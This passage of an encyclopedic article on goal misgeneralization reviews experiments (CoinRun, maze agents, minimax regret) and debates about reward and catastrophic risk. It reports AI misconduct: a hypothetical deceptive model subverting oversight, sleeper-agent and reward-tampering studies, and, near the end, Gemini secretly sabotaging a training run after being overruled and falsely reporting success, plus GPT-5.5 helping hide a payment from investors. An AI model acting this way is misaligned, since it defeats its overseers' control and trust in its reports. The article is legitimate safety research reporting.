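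A different commenter thought the examples were capability failures, not evidence of rebellious AI. On this view, the agent in the first example fails because its environment changes and it cannot adapt, while Gopher's questions are faulty pattern-matching by a system that is awkward to describe as having goals at all. The definition refers only to behaviour, so it does not require Gopher to have a goal in any deeper sense. But then attributing the questions to a wrong goal adds little to saying that the model extended a pattern too far.

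### InstructGPT and the boundary with specification gaming

OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT, using feedback from human labelers, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it would still give detailed advice on the best ways to rob a grocery store. DeepMind did not have to engineer this behaviour. At first sight, it is goal misgeneralization in a widely used system, because the model learned to be informative even when the information is harmful.

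However, the labelers had been told while the model was being trained to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have given such answers high scores. In that case, the feedback would have been at fault and the behaviour would have been specification gaming. The DeepMind team asked the InstructGPT researchers, who guessed that some labelers would have scored the answers highly and others poorly. The case remained unclassified, and "The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" calls it speculative.

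Shah and colleagues suggested a counterfactual test based on how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined to answer. If they would have preferred the refusal, the model misgeneralized; if not, it was gaming the specification. The test is sensible, but labelers who disagree about the harmful answer may well disagree about the refusal too. It is also less informative if questions of this kind never came up in training, because it then concerns feedback that nobody gave. CoinRun is easier to classify because its reward function is code that anyone can apply to any level. Shah and colleagues expected classification to become harder as systems grew more complicated, since researchers would have to analyse far more feedback and judge less obvious counterfactuals.

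Later reports still use the two categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats them as the two sources of misalignment and gives an example in which both occur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly distinguishes misspecified goals from misgeneralized ones, and uses the coin experiment to explain the latter. Some failures can fit either category. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests that reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that rewards it, can be seen as goal misgeneralization.

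### The argument for catastrophic risk

An agent that collects too many shields does no harm, but Shah and colleagues explain why the same kind of failure could be catastrophic by comparing two hypothetical systems with very advanced abilities. The intended model does what its designers want. The deceptive model has some other goal, but is intelligent enough to know that its designers will penalize it for acting against their intentions. Both behave well throughout training, so correct feedback rewards them equally and training could produce either. The deceptive model would try to subvert human oversight to carry out its plans.

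The paper's other hypothetical cases are more concrete. In one, a scheduling assistant learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, the user would rather have a video call. The assistant would arrange one if it had learned to respect the user's wishes, but if it had learned to book restaurants, it might persuade the user to go out by playing down the risk. In the other, an AI system writes changes to software, and programmers click a "merge" button to accept the useful ones. The system may learn to write useful software or to get people to click the button. Both goals lead to the same behaviour as long as the programmers judge correctly, but a system skilled enough at hacking or manipulation might later find other ways to get the clicks.

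Friedl and colleagues use a milder example of the same ambiguity. An AI system learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. It may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. They prove that if training may produce any agent that is optimal in training, and the training situations do not distinguish the intended objective from one that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, then training may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. The result depends mainly on the premise that any such agent is a possible outcome, which leaves aside how likely inductive bias makes each one.

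The deceptive model goes well beyond what the experiments showed. The CoinRun agent does well in training because the coin happens to lie where it is going, whereas the deceptive model does well because it understands its situation. Almost any goal that gave it a reason to avoid penalties would therefore suffice, even one nothing like the intended goal. None of the 2022 examples involves such an understanding, but they do support the more modest premise that correct feedback does not determine which goal a competent system learns. The argument also depends on future systems pursuing goals beyond their training, recognizing when people can correct them, and becoming capable enough to escape correction. Shah and colleagues presented this scenario as a possibility and invited research on how likely goal misgeneralization is in practice.

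### Remedies proposed in 2022

More varied training data is the most direct remedy, and it had worked in CoinRun. The cultural transmission team proposed training their agent with noisy experts and with experts whose aims differ from its own, so that it could learn when to copy and when to explore alone. But developers must know what to vary, and variation helps less against a deceptive model, which would behave well in any situation it identified as training.

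Alternatively, a system could consider several goals that all fit its training, and ask for guidance when they lead to different actions. A booking system that considered both [−1, −5, −3] and [1, −5, 2] could ask the user about the expensive night flight, where the two goals conflict. This is much harder for a large neural network, since the intended goal has to be among the candidates, and a system that considers every possible goal may ask too often to be useful. Research on inductive bias could help developers predict which goals training favours, but this was hard even for simple games.

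The remaining proposals are ways to examine how a system arrives at its behaviour. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing, which might expose a deceptive model even if it behaves perfectly. In recursive evaluation, people use other AI systems to help them judge work too complicated to check alone. But those systems are also trained models and may have misgeneralized too. In the blog post, Shah and colleagues wrote that they were working on both approaches, and they asked other researchers to add examples of goal misgeneralization to a public spreadsheet.

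## Objections, follow-up experiments and language models, 2022 to 2026

Both 2022 papers treated a correct reward as expressing the goal an agent should learn, and examined why the agent learned a different one. That same year, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a reward does not express a goal at all.

### Whether a reward is a goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, although textbooks describe reinforcement learning as training an agent to maximize reward. Suppose someone presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of spotting trash and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but it need not want to press it, because training never strengthened thoughts about the button and pressing it would make the robot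 care less about trash. Turner used the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, and did not expect training to produce one.

Much of this is compatible with goal misgeneralization. Turner himself pointed out that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it, as in the earlier red-door example. Even an agent that had learned CoinRun as intended would not be a reward optimizer, because it would pursue coins rather than the reward for collecting them. Goal misgeneralization is defined by comparing an agent's behaviour with what its designers wanted, so the concept does not depend on expecting agents to value reward.

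Turner went further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* (2022), which argues against the two-step plan of finding an objective that captures what people want and then building an AI that cares only about that objective. For example, an AI that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans has a reason to fool the evaluator. Turner would rather train the AI to care about diamonds themselves, using whatever rewards have that effect. He compared the loss function to a chisel, which need not look like the statue. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws.

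Part of the dispute is about words. According to Turner, Rohin Shah said that the view that training selects for high reward is like Newtonian mechanics, while the view that each reward reshapes the network is like quantum mechanics, which is more accurate but harder to reason with. Someone who uses the simpler description as a shortcut can still agree with Turner about what happens in training.

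They may still disagree about what to aim for. Turner thinks human values are themselves inner alignment failures, since people do not simply pursue whatever activates the brain's reward circuitry. His example is a soldier who jumps on a grenade to save friends. He infers that eliminating such failures would rule out the only process known to have produced human values. The human case shows that a mismatch between reward and goal need not be a disaster. It is weaker evidence that developers could arrange a good mismatch on purpose, because people judge the human outcome by the values the process gave them.

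### The concept in threat models

Turner expects an AI to learn many values, and thinks that people could survive if it cared enough about some of the right ones. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann also allow for a mixture of goals in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, but find it less reassuring. If a system values both honesty and making money, and can invent a great many ways to make money, some of them will probably count as honest by its own standard but dishonest by ours. The substantive disagreement is about whether approximately good values are still good enough when a very capable planner acts on them.

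Researchers also disagree about which goals training is likely to produce. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward, and describe three ways a bad goal could do so. The reward may be wrong in the same way across many tasks. The goal may concern the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximizing the number a supervisor records. Or the goal may merely accompany success, as in the 2022 demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. For instance, many real tasks require resources, so training on them could reinforce a goal of acquiring resources.

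Turner had thought an agent unlikely to adopt the goal of maximizing the recorded number. In 2023 he added a note limiting his argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly, so it does not cover an agent like PlaNet, which learns to predict rewards and then searches for actions with high predicted reward. He has since conceded that language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. He now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them spontaneously. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials.

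Ngo and colleagues also explain how training could preserve the bad goal of a system like DeepMind's hypothetical deceptive model. If the system plans only for the next moment, it acts on its goal, receives a low reward, and training changes it. But if it plans far ahead, it behaves as its trainers want, and training reinforces the bad goal because that goal motivates the good behaviour.

Goal misgeneralization has played different roles in arguments about catastrophic risk. An early forum version of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* divided the development of advanced AI into three phases and put goal misgeneralization in the last. In 2022 DeepMind's safety team reviewed published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In five of them, and in the team's own account, specification gaming and goal misgeneralization together led to an AI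 that seeks power. But the team noted that these accounts would still hold with only one of the two causes, so the case for catastrophic risk does not depend on goal misgeneralization.

One critic thought that even this was more complicated than necessary, because training on human feedback already rewards outputs that deceive people. A member of the team guessed in reply that a catastrophe from misaligned AI was about twenty times as likely to involve explicit deception as not. Neither side had an experiment that could settle the disagreement.

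### What the maze agents had learned

Turner's picture of an agent with several values was easier to test. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which Turner supervised, examined one of the agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In the agent's training mazes, the cheese lay somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner.

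The team ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so "go to the corner" describes this network poorly. A statistical model that used only three distances, including the distance from the cheese to the point where the paths divide, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the team controlled for the length of the path, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent towards it.

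Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. One could also describe it as having a single goal that trades off closeness to the cheese against closeness to the corner. This kind of ambiguity is common when inferring goals from behaviour, and looking inside the network only partly resolves it.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of numbers that correspond roughly to positions in the maze) tracked the cheese. The team replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the dividing point changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen spot. This did not work for every spot, and moving the real cheese worked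 better, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

The study explains part of the failure and predicts it moderately well, but does not prevent it. It also shows that a misgeneralizing agent can still represent the intended goal internally and use it.

The experiment with the yellow line and the yellow gem turned out to have a more mundane explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found that shrinking the original images to the size the agent sees made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained more than 1,000 agents in it.

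Most of the first 100 agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when the researchers made it green. The way the agents receive images explains this better than a choice between colour and shape does. Each image arrives as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that relies on red will favour a yellow gem over a green line, but one that relies on green may not.

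On a black background, about half the agents preferred red lines and half preferred green lines. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. Their preference between the two lines accounted for a little over half of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so other factors also affected it. Among 512 further agents trained to reach a white line, one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

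Ramanauskas and Şimşek explain much of the original result. They also give a reason to doubt predictions based on one trained model, because repeating the same training with a new seed can produce a different goal. Their mazes were very simple, though, and they expect that agents trained on richer images might show a real preference for colour or shape.

### Attempts to prevent the failure

The first attempts to prevent the failure used the game CoinRun. In the paper *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong and colleagues tested the company Aligned AI's algorithm, ACE. ACE let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, and compared what the agent saw with the training levels. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person looked at an image typical of each and chose the coin, and the agent trained on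 that reward for another 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the reward | 71.70% |

This approach is close to the 2022 proposal that a system should consider several goals and ask which is right. It prevented part of the failure with a single human choice, but the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. It also needed access to levels of the new kind before the test. Because ACE is proprietary, outsiders cannot easily find out how it would do on a problem where the right goal is harder to guess.

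An agent could also get help while it is acting. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, paired a standard CoinRun agent with an expert agent trained on levels with moved coins. The expert chose the next move whenever the standard agent's action probabilities suggested it was uncertain. The team tried five measures of this uncertainty and ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

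All five helped, but the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and seldom when it passed the coin. Deciding when to ask with software that looks for unusual images worked better than using the action probabilities. Asking at random moments did about as well as the software and significantly better than the action probabilities, probably because random requests came early enough for the expert to steer the agent to the coin.

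To find out why, the team trained two programs directly on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program given the game image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never otherwise. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all.

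The cheese agent, by contrast, did represent the cheese. A likely reason is that the cheese moved around within the corner region during training, so the agent had to look for it, whereas the CoinRun agent could earn every reward without noticing the coin. If so, asking for help has a basic limit, because an agent cannot be unsure about something it does not perceive, and it may need help most in those cases.

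The most general remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that the intended goal and the proxy conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that always follows the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in these, so it loses at most α on average. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score. If it accepts any policy within ε of the best, and α ≤ ε, it may accept the one that follows the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves this, and proposes to minimize the worst case instead of the average. A policy's regret on a level θ is its shortfall from the best achievable score:

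G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the basic version of the proof, the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, however rare, and therefore on any new mixture of those levels. In practice, an adversary program keeps choosing levels where the agent's regret seems highest.

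Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors tested this in three grid worlds modelled on the earlier mazes and on Keys and Chests. With ordinary training, agents followed the proxy until levels that separated the two goals made up about 10% of the total in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. In one of the worlds where ordinary training needed about 10%, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. The best method succeeded in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

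That method had an unrealistic advantage because it calculated the best achievable score exactly. A more realistic version estimated that score from the best one the agent had obtained on a level. In Keys and Chests, the agent rarely got high scores by chance on the levels that mattered, and the version with the more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. When no training level separated the goals, even the best method needed an adversary that could create such levels.

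Regret-based training therefore prevents goal misgeneralization in these worlds more reliably than random variation does, and developers do not have to know the proxy in advance. The method requires a way to generate situations that reveal the proxy and a reward that is still correct in them, both of which a game's code provides.

### Evidence from language models

The feedback used to train a commercial language model is harder to inspect than the reward function of CoinRun. In 2022, DeepMind's reviewers adopted a strict standard under which feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. They admitted that a single badly scored example among a huge number would then make any failure count as specification gaming. Almost no failure of a large language model could therefore count as goal misgeneralization. A more useful test is whether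 the feedback was correct in cases like the one that went wrong.

Several well-known kinds of misbehaviour do not meet even this looser test. Models that write the expected answers into a program, instead of solving the problem, typically do so because the tests reward it. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Training on a narrow task had broad effects, but the training examples were themselves bad. The example in Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety also involves specification gaming, so its feedback was not fully correct either.

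*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* cites a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well in training and badly when the date indicated deployment. The bad behaviour often survived later safety training. This is evidence that correct feedback can fail to remove an unwanted goal, but the researchers had created that goal with feedback that rewarded it.

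The misbehaving agents of 2026 are harder to classify. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models from six companies in simulated workplaces and searched for serious failures. In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent on a training run meant to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project's records showed that Gemini had objected to the plan and that the project lead had overruled it. In the run the team describes in most detail, Gemini secretly substituted a file of zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It reported a routine success and admitted the change only when asked directly.

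Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another 8. Ten of the other eleven models never interfered secretly, though all of them sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as a ranking, because they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output also expressed suspicion that the scenario was a test. The scenario gave Gemini a history of objecting, so it may partly have been continuing that role.

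In another scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped a company founder hide a $35,000 payment from investors but refused to falsify the board's minutes. In a different run, it warned the investors against the founder's wishes. Its help with the fraud raises the same unanswered question about feedback as InstructGPT's advice on robbery.

The agents were certainly competent, but it is unclear whether their training feedback was correct. For Gemini, even the intended goal is uncertain, because Google has not published a behaviour specification comparable to Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Perhaps training rewarded agents that acted on ethical objections, or perhaps it penalized every act of sabotage and Gemini generalized badly anyway. The transcripts are consistent with both explanations, but only the second would be goal misgeneralization.
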